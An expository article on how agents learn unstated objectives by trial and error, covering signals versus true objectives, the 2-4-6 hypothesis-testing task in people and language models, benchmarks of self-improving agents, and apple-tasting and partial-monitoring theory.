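# Learning an unstated objective by trial and error, and how an agent can tell that it has improved

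## Learning toward a goal that nobody has stated

An agent learns an unstated objective by trial and error when it acts, observes something about the result, changes how it acts and tries again, while nobody tells it what counts as doing well. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Examples include a child who picks up the rules of a card game by playing it and a program that has to win a video game without a manual. This kind of learning matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because an agent that misjudges its own progress can drift away from that goal while its recorded results steadily improve.

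The *unstated objective* is the standard that actually determines how well the agent has done. The *signal* is any evidence of how well it did that the agent observes after an attempt, such as a score, an error message or a customer's complaint. Between attempts the agent revises its *heuristics*, which are rules of thumb that often help but carry no guarantee. Minsky used the word similarly in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), and thought a heuristic that caused occasional failures was worth having if it improved performance overall. An agent that improves by trying, observing and revising such rules is a *heuristic learning agent*. Its rules may be stored in the weights of a neural network, in a file of notes that a language model rereads before each task, or in source code. Jiayi Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses "heuristic learning" only for the narrower case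 in which a coding agent revises a program.

### Means-ends analysis, which needs a stated goal

Most early AI programs, by contrast, were given an explicit goal. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which worked by *means-ends analysis*. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the user had to supply a start state, a goal state, operators that turn one state into another, and a table linking each kind of difference to operators likely to reduce it. The program found a difference between the current state and the goal, applied an operator for that kind of difference, and repeated the process from the new state. If the operator could not be applied to the current state, the program first set a subgoal of reaching a state where it could.

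*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) illustrates this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. The solution must have the form "X = some number". The equation has an unwanted CX on the right, so the program subtracts CX from both sides. It then subtracts the unwanted B on the left from both sides, and divides both sides by the remaining coefficient, (A − C). Fewer differences from the required form remain after each step, which shows that the program is making progress.

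Let d(x, g) be the difference between the current state x and the goal g. A step from x to x′ is progress if d(x′, g) < d(x, g). Both sides of the inequality depend on g, so an agent that doesn't know g can't calculate either side and can't start means-ends analysis.

Even with a stated goal, a progress check can go wrong. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, reran Simon's 1961 Heuristic Compiler from a printout. The program writes short routines by means-ends analysis. After each operation, it tests whether the routine has improved and stops if it has not. For one of Simon's published examples, the printout contained two descriptions of the desired routine. The program always tried the same kind of description first, made no progress with it and stopped. When they deleted that description, the program used the other one and produced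 exactly the code that Simon had published.

Newell and Simon also addressed the question in Plato's *Meno* of how someone searching for something they don't know can recognise it when they find it. They answered that anyone who states a problem supplies a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. A person can know how to test a solution without knowing how to produce one. An agent with an unstated objective has a generator but no test of its own. Someone or something else applies the test, and the agent observes part of the outcome or none of it.

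An agent that has a test for success still needs a way to judge the steps toward it. Checkmate is a clear test for winning at chess, but Newell and Simon pointed out that chess programs must choose moves long before checkmate, using "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of whether a line of play leads toward a win. Such a measure is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the objective, and it can rise without the agent getting any closer to the objective.

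### Learning from comparisons and from reward

Minsky had already considered a machine that has no test and can only compare two attempts and pick the better one. "No goal is defined," he wrote, but if the comparisons are transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), one can at least define progress and ask the machine to do its best in the time available. He cautioned that comparison alone gives no advantage over trying every possibility, and that the machine also needs some way to tell which untried attempts resemble the good ones.

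His simplest method for this was hill-climbing. For example, a machine might face a sealed box with several dials and one readout. It nudges each dial, notes which changes raise the readout, moves all the dials a little way in the best direction and repeats until the readout stops rising. The machine needs no description of what is inside the box.

*Reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that deals most directly with trial and error, also does without such a description. A program receives a number, the *reward*, after its actions. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody shows it correct answers. A typical algorithm estimates how much reward tends to follow each action and shifts the policy toward actions that brought more than expected. The program can do this without knowing the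 rule that generates the reward.

Textbooks usually define the objective as the expected total reward, so a policy that earns more reward on average is by definition better. This convention causes problems when someone has chosen the reward to stand in for something else, such as a satisfied user or a correct scientific theory. Reward is then one signal among others, and the objective should have a separate symbol.

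### Where the standard comes from

An objective can go unstated for quite different reasons, and they affect what the agent could possibly find out.

Often the environment fixes the goal and the agent observes little more than whether it has succeeded. *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) formalizes this situation. A solution must satisfy a list of hidden constraints. The agent proposes a candidate, and an oracle either confirms that it is valid or returns the index of one constraint it violates, without revealing the constraint's content. This is like a web form that rejects an application with "error 7" and no explanation. Although the oracle's answers are always true, the agent can hardly tell whether it is improving. If the oracle returns "constraint 3" for one candidate and "constraint 5" for the next, the second may violate fewer constraints than the first,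 or it may violate more, including constraint 3.

*OPINE-World* (2026) contains a log from a game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game puzzles without instructions. The agent had worked out how to fill three cups at once and evidently took that to be the goal. It filled all three, but the reward was 0. The agent checked that it still had moves left, about 84, and concluded that filling the cups was not the win condition. It was right that full cups are not enough to win, but they may still be necessary.

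In other cases people can recognise the goal but cannot spell it out. Someone who asks for a friendlier letter may know the right draft on sight but be unable to write down a rule that picks it out. The agent then learns from approval, corrections and complaints. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied a related problem in agents that carry out tasks on websites and keep written lessons from each one. Ambiguous requests led the agents to misunderstand tasks and store wrong lessons, which carried over into later tasks. Those tasks were vaguely worded but had a definite marking scheme. The problem is harder when a user makes up her mind while reading the drafts, because there is no finished standard for the agent to discover.

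Sometimes nobody has set a goal at all. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent called Eko, whose designers placed it on an island and gave it nothing to do. According to the paper, Eko explored, built things, made up games, and wrote what it found into text files. Agents later reused some of these discoveries on tasks they had never been preparing for. The files also preserved some false beliefs.

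An agent with no stated goal can still choose goals by a measure of its own. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews two such measures. *Learning progress* is the expected fall in the agent's prediction errors, so the agent seeks out whatever it is currently getting better at predicting. *Competence progress* is the improvement in the agent's performance as it learns. The agent can use either one to choose what to learn, but neither measures whether what it learns is useful to anyone.

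The categories can overlap. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for agents that improve themselves, the instructions state an aim, for instance to "improve reliable reasoning on unfamiliar tasks". But the agent isn't told which benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) it will be tested on, and it gets no feedback from them.

### What "I have improved" claims

Let A be the agent's present policy, in a broad sense that covers its weights, its notes and its program. A revision replaces A with B. Write U(A) for how well A does by the objective, and S(A) for the signal that the agent observes when it tries A out. The statement "I have improved" claims that

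U(B) > U(A).

The agent can check only whether

S(B) > S(A).

A rise in S is an *apparent gain*, which may or may not be a rise in U. If nobody has set a goal, U has no value yet, and the claim that it rose is neither true nor false until someone supplies a standard. The later tasks supplied one for what Eko had learned.

It matters which part of a system observes S. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a *harness*, the program around a language model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. The acting agent performs simulated scientific tasks and never sees the evaluator that judges it. A separate reviewing step receives the full scorecard and proposes changes to the acting agent's instructions. The system as a whole can therefore check its progress quite well, although the acting agent alone could not check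 it at all.

The step from S to U can fail in four ways.

The signal may not show whether a change helped. A job applicant rewrites her covering letter after twenty applications that nobody answered, and cannot tell whether the new letter is better. Here S(A) and S(B) are equal, or missing, whatever happened to U. Minsky thought this a more basic obstacle for hill-climbing than the better-known danger of getting stuck on a low peak. He observed that in hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat "mesas" on which an agent that takes small steps wanders without learning anything. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) studied a nearly extreme case, asking whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. In its simulated world, learning and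 evolution together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone. Improvement can therefore occur without a score for each attempt, although here the survival of some organisms and not others still provided feedback.

The signal may be noisy. A runner buys new shoes and finishes ten seconds faster on a day with a tailwind. If she ran the race again the gain might vanish. Ye and colleagues measured noise of this kind by running identical experiments three times. On 180 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, an agent with no memory and no learning differed by 4.4 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The standard deviation across those runs was 1.98 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between two single runs of the same unchanged agent has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.98, or about 2.8 points, so an agent that compared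 one run before a revision with one run after it would often find a "gain" of two or three points where nothing had changed. With ten runs of each version the figure falls to about 0.9. (Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so these numbers are rough too.)

Learning can make the noise worse. When Ye and colleagues added ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons from successes and failures, the gap on the same 180 tasks grew to 7.8 points. Early luck affects which lessons the agent stores, and those lessons affect what it does later. Across all of WebArena, the method gained 1.5 points on average, with a p-value of 0.23, which means that if the method had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time.

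The signal may measure something other than improvement. If a restaurant owner judges his dishes by how many plates come back clean, serving smaller portions will make the food seem better. More trials would not correct this error, because it does not average out. A signal can also fall when the agent has not got worse. In two of the task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, run in their usual order, an agent that learned nothing began with a success rate of around 75% and fell below 40% after the 150th task, because the later tasks were harder. An agent that tracked its own success rate would have concluded that it was getting worse. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar games, describes an agent that revised its plan for seating guests and saw its score rise from 100 to 115. The paper notes that the guest list had also changed, so the rise does not establish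 that the new plan was better. The instructions in *RSI-Env* rule out longer reasoning and wordier answers as objectives, presumably because an agent could easily increase length and mistake it for quality.

Finally, the agent may misread why it succeeded or failed. Suppose a baker adds more salt and bakes the loaf longer, gets better bread, and wrongly credits the salt. The improvement is real and would repeat tomorrow, so S and U agree about this revision. The misreading does harm at the next revision, when he adds extra salt to everything he bakes.

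Ye and colleagues come close to isolating this failure. They had found a language model's judgments of task success noisy, so they gave the part of the system that writes the lessons the true result of each task instead. The agents still stored advice to use APIs in an environment where they could only operate a browser. When the tasks came in shuffled order, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower on average than one without memory. Clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss, which suggests that wrong lessons caused part of it but leaves most of it unexplained.

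*Learn2Play Bench* describes an agent playing GemForge, a game in which players fuse gems using recipes they have to discover. After one fusion failed, the agent wrote down "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. It had stopped trying the only moves that could have shown the rule to be false, and scoring 426 again was no evidence for or against it. This single case was picked to illustrate a mechanism and doesn't show how often agents do this.

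## Guessing a hidden rule: the 2-4-6 task in people and in language models

A player in the 2-4-6 task has to work out a hidden rule from yes-or-no answers, and can get many yeses in a row while believing the wrong rule. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave the task to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other. They wrote down other triples, with a reason for each, and after each one he said whether it fitted. He asked them to use as few triples as possible and to announce the rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it. If they announced a wrong rule, he told them it was wrong and they carried on until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

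The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Six of the 29 participants got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong rule was that the numbers go up by two.

Wason didn't ask participants to rate their confidence, so the evidence for it is indirect. They had all agreed to announce a rule only when they were highly confident, and he reported that the 13 people who announced exactly one wrong rule were considerably surprised to learn of their mistake. Another student tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, and was told that all three fit the rule. She announced that the rule was adding two each time, reasoning that the numbers could "hardly have any other connection". She gave up after 45 minutes without finding the rule.

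### What a yes is worth

Suppose a player is choosing between "add two each time" and "any ascending numbers", and tries 6-8-10. Both rules predict a yes. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an answer favours one rule over another. It is the probability of the answer under the first rule divided by its probability under the second:

P(yes | add two) / P(yes | ascending) = 1 / 1 = 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two rules after the answer are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so twenty more triples of the same kind would not change them either.

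The triple 1-2-3 is a much better test because "add two" predicts a no and "ascending" predicts a yes. A yes gives a ratio of 0/1 = 0 and eliminates "add two", while a no would eliminate "ascending". But a no doesn't always help distinguish the rules. Both predict a no for 6-4-2, so the ratio there is 1 again.

The yes to 6-8-10 is of some use, because there are more than two possible rules. One of Wason's participants, for example, announced that the numbers add up to twelve. Suppose a player starts out giving "add two" a probability of 60%, "adds up to twelve" 30% and "ascending" 10%. The yes to 6-8-10 eliminates "adds up to twelve" and raises the other two to about 86% and 14%. The player is right to feel surer of "add two", but it is still six times as likely as "ascending", just as it was before the answer. If the player then tries 14-16-18 and gets another yes, none of the probabilities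 change.

A run of successes is therefore evidence of progress only to the extent that a wrong guess would probably have broken the run. In Wason's experiment, people who got the rule right first time had broken it with an average of 21% of the triples they tried before announcing it, compared with 4% for people who announced a wrong rule first. Judging progress by the share of yeses would have put the second group ahead. That group also stopped sooner, after 3.7 triples on average compared with 8.0, and 15 of its 22 members never tried a triple that conflicted with the reasons they had given.

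Hearing that a rule was wrong helped most of them. Of the 13 people with one wrong announcement, ten got the rule right next time and three made no further announcement. Others changed only the wording. One man, told that his rule that the numbers must ascend at regular intervals was wrong, at once announced that the third number must exceed the second by as much as the second exceeds the first, which is the same rule. Wason thought such participants believed they had changed the rule when they had changed only their description of it. An agent that keeps its rules as written notes could make the same mistake.

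### When testing one's own guess makes sense

Wason had chosen a rule that would mislead people who tried only triples that fitted their guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this habit is often sensible. They called it the *positive test strategy*, which means trying cases that one expects to have the property being tested. A *negative test* is a case that one expects not to have it. They pointed out that people had confused making negative tests with looking for evidence against a guess, though the two are the same only in some situations.

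Suppose the guess is again "add two each time". If the true rule is broader, such as "any ascending numbers", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so only a negative test such as 1-2-3 can expose the error. If the true rule is narrower, such as "consecutive even numbers", every triple outside the guess is also outside the rule, so only a positive test such as 1-3-5 can expose the error. If the true rule is "three even numbers", it partly overlaps with the guess, and either kind of test can expose the error. The positive test 1-3-5 gets an unexpected "no", and the negative test 4-6-2 gets an unexpected "yes".

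A player usually doesn't know which of these situations holds, but Klayman and Ha showed that rough knowledge of how common the property is can help. Let p be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the guess covers the same share. Then the guess wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases lie within a set of size p, and the omitted ones are scattered over a set of size 1 − p. Therefore

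P(a positive test refutes the guess) / P(a negative test refutes it) = (1 − p) / p.

For a disease that affects 1% of people, the ratio is 99. A doctor whose theory of who gets the disease is roughly right will find its mistakes far sooner by examining people who should have the disease according to the theory than by examining everybody else. Klayman and Ha argued that most things people try to predict are rare in this way, so positive testing is a good default. The best choice also depends on which kind of error is worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid bad hires should check the applicants who looked good, while a health service worried about missing cases of a contagious disease should check people who tested negative.

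The argument holds only if the guess covers about as many triples as the true rule, and in Wason's task it covers far fewer. About a sixth of all triples ascend, because three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, but almost none go up by exactly two. A positive test can never refute "add two", whereas a random triple refutes it about one time in six. Six random triples would therefore expose the error with a probability of 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, so someone who wrote down random numbers would have learned more than many of the participants did. Such mismatches are probably common early on, when a learner has seen a few examples that happen to resemble each other.

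Klayman and Ha also describe a change to the task that helped people a great deal without asking them to make negative tests. In an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), the experimenter called ascending triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and made positive tests of each. A triple that someone expects to be MED is also a negative test of their guess about DAX.

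### Language models on the same task

The WILT benchmark (2024), an early version of the task for language models, allowed up to 30 test triples before a guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model solved more than 26% of WILT's 50 problems. Its own, larger experiment tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without "thinking mode", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model played 80 games with 16 rules. In each game, it saw a starting triple that fitted several plausible rules, then alternated between stating a guess and testing a triple for up to 45 turns.

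With a plain instruction, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring was generous in counting a game as solved if any guess matched the rule, so a model did not have to know which of its guesses was right. Jhaveri and colleagues also checked each triple a model tested against a program version of its current guess. Depending on the model, about 12% to 42% of the triples did not fit. Because the hidden rules were mostly broad, these triples were the most likely to refute a wrong guess, and models that tested more of them tended to succeed more often.

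That correlation doesn't establish that the tests caused the success. All three Qwen3 models solved more of their games in thinking mode, even though they made fewer tests that conflicted with their guesses. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of its games without thinking mode and 41% with it, while the share of such tests fell from about a third to an eighth.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. In one, "Think-in-Opposites", the model had to pick a property of its last triple and construct a new triple that was opposite in that respect. The other used the DAX and MED labels. Among the six models in thinking mode, average success rose from 42% to 56%. For the five models without it, the published results average 19% with the plain instruction, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with DAX and MED. Perhaps keeping track of two rules at once is too hard for a model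 that has no room to reason.

Fine-tuning Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, with the prompt left out, also helped. The trained models did about as well on new number rules as the prompted ones. They also got better at finding out which objects switch on a machine, though a prompt written for that task helped more. On AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained 8B model solved 60% with up to five retries, against 33% for the original. The 32B model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the model was told before each retry that its answer was wrong, this is evidence that it got better at using that feedback, but not that it got better at judging its own answers.

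*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original puzzle. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animal". The player had 20 turns. On each turn it could test three more items or guess the rule, and it learned whether a guess was correct. Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, winning 12%.

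Following Klayman and Ha, Bertolazzi and colleagues had a model classify how each guess related to the true rule. For almost all the models tested, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns, and on those turns a positive test could not have refuted it. Yet among models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive. The figure for GPT-5.2-Chat was 27%. The share of tests that refuted the current guess ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

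The same link appeared within single models. In games that GPT-5.2-Chat won, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in games it lost. Some of this difference could be due to the difficulty of the hidden rules. When the rule was "artifact", most models won at most 30% of games, and positive testing was at its highest. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences between models but not between rules. The prompting experiments of Jhaveri and colleagues are better evidence that the way a model tests its guesses affects its success, because they changed how the same model tested its guesses and its success changed too, at least in thinking mode.

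After refuting a wrong guess, the player still needs a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its guesses most often but was not among the two most successful models. In 92% of its lost games, GPT-5.2-Chat tried at least one rule about spelling or wording, such as "all items start with the letter a". Some of the stronger models reached the right rule but then dropped it or ran out of turns without submitting it. This illustrates the problem in the *Meno* of finding what you are looking for and not recognising it.

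### A curriculum of hidden rules

Players of these games choose their own tests, but most agents at work get corrections on whatever they happen to have done. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLR-Bench, a benchmark built around the second situation. For example, an agent might have to write a program that counts flight segments for each department of a company, excluding those "in review queue B8". The instructions name Lufthansa as one airline in the queue and state that the label stands for a real-world category, but they don't identify the category, which is the founding members of Star Alliance.

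The agent first gets up to three practice attempts and updates its notes after each. If it writes a program that leaves out only Lufthansa, the program fails, and the agent learns that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and that ITA Airways does not. It then writes a new program for a *held-out test*, an evaluation on cases that were not used to make the revision. The test inputs include founding members that the feedback never mentioned, such as United Airlines, and similar airlines that don't belong. The agent has to infer the category to pass this test, whereas it can pass practice just by adding Thai Airways to a list.

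There are 20 such chains of tasks with four levels each, and every level adds another hidden rule. Each test has five inputs. At level k, k of them each contain unseen members of one category, and the others contain only the examples from the instructions. A program that applies each rule only to its example scores 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the four levels, or 50% on average. The scores on the 200 inputs with unseen members matter most, because such a program scores zero on them.

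Qiu and colleagues compared six methods by which an agent rewrites its own notes, prompt or skills. They added two simple references, a *frozen agent* that never updates anything and a *history reference* in which the model sees all its earlier practice programs and the feedback on them, but uses no method. They also ran each method and the history reference with a *lesson*, a fixed text explaining that labels stand for well-known named groupings and how to use feedback to pick one out, without naming any grouping. The table gives average test scores in per cent with two language models, GPT-6-Luna and the stronger GPT-6-Sol.

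| | Luna, feedback alone | Luna, with lesson | Sol, feedback alone | Sol, with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent (no feedback) | 47.8 | – | 32.5 | – |
| History reference | 52.3 | 63.5 | 70.3 | 83.8 |
| ACE (edits a list of strategies) | 52.5 | 67.0 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (rewrites a cheatsheet) | 52.8 | 68.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| GEPA (rewrites the prompt) | 49.5 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
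| EvoSkill (collects skills) | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 70.5 |
| Training-Free GRPO (compares groups of attempts) | 48.0 | 49.5 | 35.8 | 31.2 |
| ReasoningBank (retrieves stored lessons) | 33.5 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 20.8 |

With Luna and feedback alone, none of the methods learned much. Each condition ran only once per chain, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the failure on inputs with unseen members is clear. ACE passed practice on 95% of levels and solved 8% of those inputs. Its success in practice was misleading in the same way as a run of yeses to 6-8-10, because a list of known members and the actual category predict the same results there. A player can likewise win a video game level with a wrong theory. In one chain, ACE's notes listed Lufthansa and Thai Airways as confirmed members and included an instruction to go by the exact airline name. With the lesson, the notes for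 the same chain identified B8 as Star Alliance.

The lists could be a cautious response to thin evidence, since many categories fit two members and one non-member. Qiu and colleagues tested this by revealing another member from the second practice attempt on, so that a list built after the first attempt failed again. ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet mostly added the new member to the list. The rate at which ACE left out a member it had never seen fell from 12% under ordinary practice to 9.5%, while the rate for the history reference rose from 19.5% to 42%. The same model could use the evidence that lists fail when it saw the raw record, but the methods' summaries seem to have lost that evidence.

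The lesson's effect came mostly from its claim about what kind of rule to expect. That claim alone raised ACE to 71.5%, while the instructions for using the evidence raised it only to 55%. The low scores without the lesson are therefore more understandable, because the feedback identifies a single category only if the agent already assumes that labels mean named groupings. Without that assumption, an agent cannot rule out "airlines based outside Italy", which also includes Lufthansa and Thai Airways and excludes ITA Airways. When ACE received the assumption at level 1 only, it still averaged 63.8%, so much of the benefit carried over to new categories.

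Sol mostly made the assumption without being told to. From feedback alone, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with Sol solved 59% and 60% of the inputs with unseen members, and the lesson added only 3 to 5.5 points to their overall scores. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the models, because Qiu and colleagues had selected categories that Luna could only partly identify from feedback. But it shows that an agent can infer the rule in this task without being told what kind of rule it is.

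Some methods still did poorly with the stronger model. ReasoningBank retrieved general advice to look for the full category behind an example, and the agent then left out airlines that merely sounded right. It correctly kept 51% of non-members in the count with Luna and 21% with Sol. Its guesses were too broad, whereas ACE's had been too narrow. Training-Free GRPO draws lessons only when some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. It never passed a practice level, so it had nothing to compare and its notes stayed empty with both models. To check that a new skill helps, EvoSkill keeps it only if the practice score rises. With Luna it accepted no skill in 9 of the 20 chains. Practice was scored all-or-nothing, so a skill that captured only part of what was missing left the score unchanged.

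## When results are hidden: apple tasting and the limits of learning from partial feedback

A player in the 2-4-6 task gets an answer to every triple, but many learners get an answer only after some of their choices. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that sees one item at a time, accepts or rejects it, and gets feedback only if it accepts. With apples, the learner notices when it eats a bad one but not when it throws a good one away.

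Such a learner can easily think it has improved when it has become worse. Suppose 60 of every 100 apples are good. A buyer tastes 70 of them and likes 55, a success rate of 79%. She has eaten 15 bad apples and thrown away 5 good ones, so she has made 20 mistakes. With the next 100 apples she is stricter and tastes only 40, of which 38 are good. Her success rate has risen to 95%, but she has eaten 2 bad apples and thrown away 22 good ones, so she has made 24 mistakes.

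To find out about the good apples she throws away, she has to taste some that she expects to be bad. Suppose her sorting method would make at most M mistakes, however many apples came, if she saw every result, and that she changes her rule only after discovering a mistake. She tastes each rejected apple with a small probability q. On average, she meets about 1/q wrongly rejected apples before she tastes one and corrects the rule, so she wrongly rejects at most about M/q apples. Over T apples, the random tastings add an average of at most qT bad apples. The total, M/q + qT, is smallest when q = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(MT). With M = 10 and a million apples, she should taste about 0.3% of the apples she would otherwise reject. She might make about 6,300 mistakes, compared with 10 if she saw every result.

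In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) constructed the first widely applicable learner that makes no random choices. Its mistakes also grow as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner may choose which item to judge next but still gets no feedback on items it rejects.

### Losses and signals

Partial monitoring is a general theory of learners that see only part of what happens. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with two tables. The loss table L gives the loss for each action under each possible outcome, and the feedback table H gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables in advance. In each round, it chooses an action while the environment chooses an outcome. It then sees the matching entry in H, but not the outcome or the loss.

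If all the apples look alike, apple tasting has these two tables, written here as one:

| | Good apple | Bad apple |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | loss 0, signal "sweet" | loss 1, signal "sour" |
| Discard | loss 1, no signal | loss 0, no signal |

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action, which here is either tasting every apple or discarding every apple. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed action.

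To tell whether action a beats action b, the learner has to estimate the difference between their losses from the signals. It can do so if it can attach a number v to every signal of every action k so that, for each outcome j,

Σₖ vₖ(H(k, j)) = L(a, j) − L(b, j).

Tasting an apple instead of discarding it lowers the loss by 1 if the apple is good and raises it by 1 if the apple is bad. The learner can therefore count −1 for "sweet", +1 for "sour" and 0 for no signal. The average over the apples it tastes estimates the difference in loss between tasting and discarding, as long as it doesn't taste only promising ones. When the estimate needs signals from several actions, the learner can choose each action with a known probability and divide that action's numbers by its probability, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

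If no such numbers exist, there are two mixtures of outcomes that produce the same signals but different loss differences, and no amount of data can tell them apart.

In matrix form, let ℓₐ be the vector of action a's losses, with one entry per outcome. Let Sₖ be the *signal matrix* of action k. It has a row for each signal, with a 1 under every outcome that produces the signal and a 0 elsewhere. A game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of actions,

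ℓₐ − ℓ_b ∈ ⊕ₖ Im Sₖᵀ, with k ranging over all actions.

The right-hand side is the set of all vectors the learner can build by adding multiples of the rows of the signal matrices.

*Local observability* is a stricter condition, but it applies only to neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if a slight shift in outcome frequencies can change the best choice directly from one to the other. The learner must be able to work out the difference between the two actions' losses from the signals they produce, together with the signals from any action that does equally well whenever the two tie for best. It can then learn which of the two is better without playing anything clearly worse.

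Bartók and colleagues proved that these conditions determine how fast the best possible learner's regret grows in the worst case. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Type of game | Growth of regret | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 | Choosing between a free ticket and the same ticket at a price |
| Locally observable | √T | 1,000 | Two slot machines |
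| Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Testing fireworks by setting them off |
| Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 | Sorting files without ever hearing the result |

No finite game has a rate between these, such as T^0.9. For outcomes chosen by an adversary, Bartók and colleagues left out some special cases, such as games where two actions have identical losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) extended the theorem to all finite games. The same conditions and rates hold, up to logarithmic factors, in games whose losses depend linearly on unknown quantities. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) showed this for random outcomes, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) showed it for arbitrary ones.

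The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar options apart. Suppose two slot machines differ by ε in average payout. A player needs about 1/ε² plays to tell which is better, and she loses ε on average with each play on the worse machine, so she loses about 1/ε while learning. The hardest case is ε = 1/√T, where she can hardly detect the difference in T plays and would lose εT = √T by playing the worse machine throughout.

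A factory might ship or scrap each batch of fireworks without ever learning whether it was a dud. It loses 1 if it ships a dud batch or scraps a good one. It can also set a batch off to see whether it works, which always loses 1. Testing is therefore never the best choice for a batch, but only testing can show whether shipping or scrapping is better. After n tests the factory knows the share of duds to within about 1/√n, and an error of that size leads to a loss of about T/√n over T batches. The total loss, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). With a million batches, that means about 10,000 tests and a similar loss from the remaining uncertainty.

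Bartók and colleagues give the example of a seller who sees only whether a customer buys. Suppose he tries prices of £1 and £3. A customer willing to pay at most £1 and one willing to pay at most £2 both buy at £1 and refuse at £3, so he can't tell them apart. Yet charging £1 loses him a pound on the second customer and nothing on the first. He can distinguish them by asking £2, but then he has to try that price even when it is a bad one.

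*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) attributes the difference between the two rates to how much the learner must lose to get information, which is a little with the slot machines and a lot with the fireworks. Both are worst-case rates. If the outcomes come from a fixed distribution under which one action is clearly best, the regret of the algorithm that Bartók and colleagues designed for random outcomes grows only logarithmically with T in a locally observable game.

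### Why some games are hopeless

A clerk has to keep or destroy each of 1,000 old files and never hears whether she decided correctly. In one possible world she should keep every file, and in another she should destroy every file. Her experience is the same in both worlds, so whatever method she uses, with or without chance, she keeps the same expected number of files in both. Call that number k. Then

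expected errors in the "keep" world = 1,000 − k

expected errors in the "destroy" world = k.

The two add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. Tossing a coin for each file gives an expected 500 errors in both worlds, and no method can guarantee fewer. The best fixed action makes no errors, so her regret equals the number of errors she makes. Over T files, her expected regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of the worlds.

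In terms of the 2-4-6 task, everything the clerk observes has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two worlds, meaning it is equally likely in both. If she switches from keeping files to destroying them and announces that she has improved, she makes the same announcement in both worlds, even though she has got worse in one of them.

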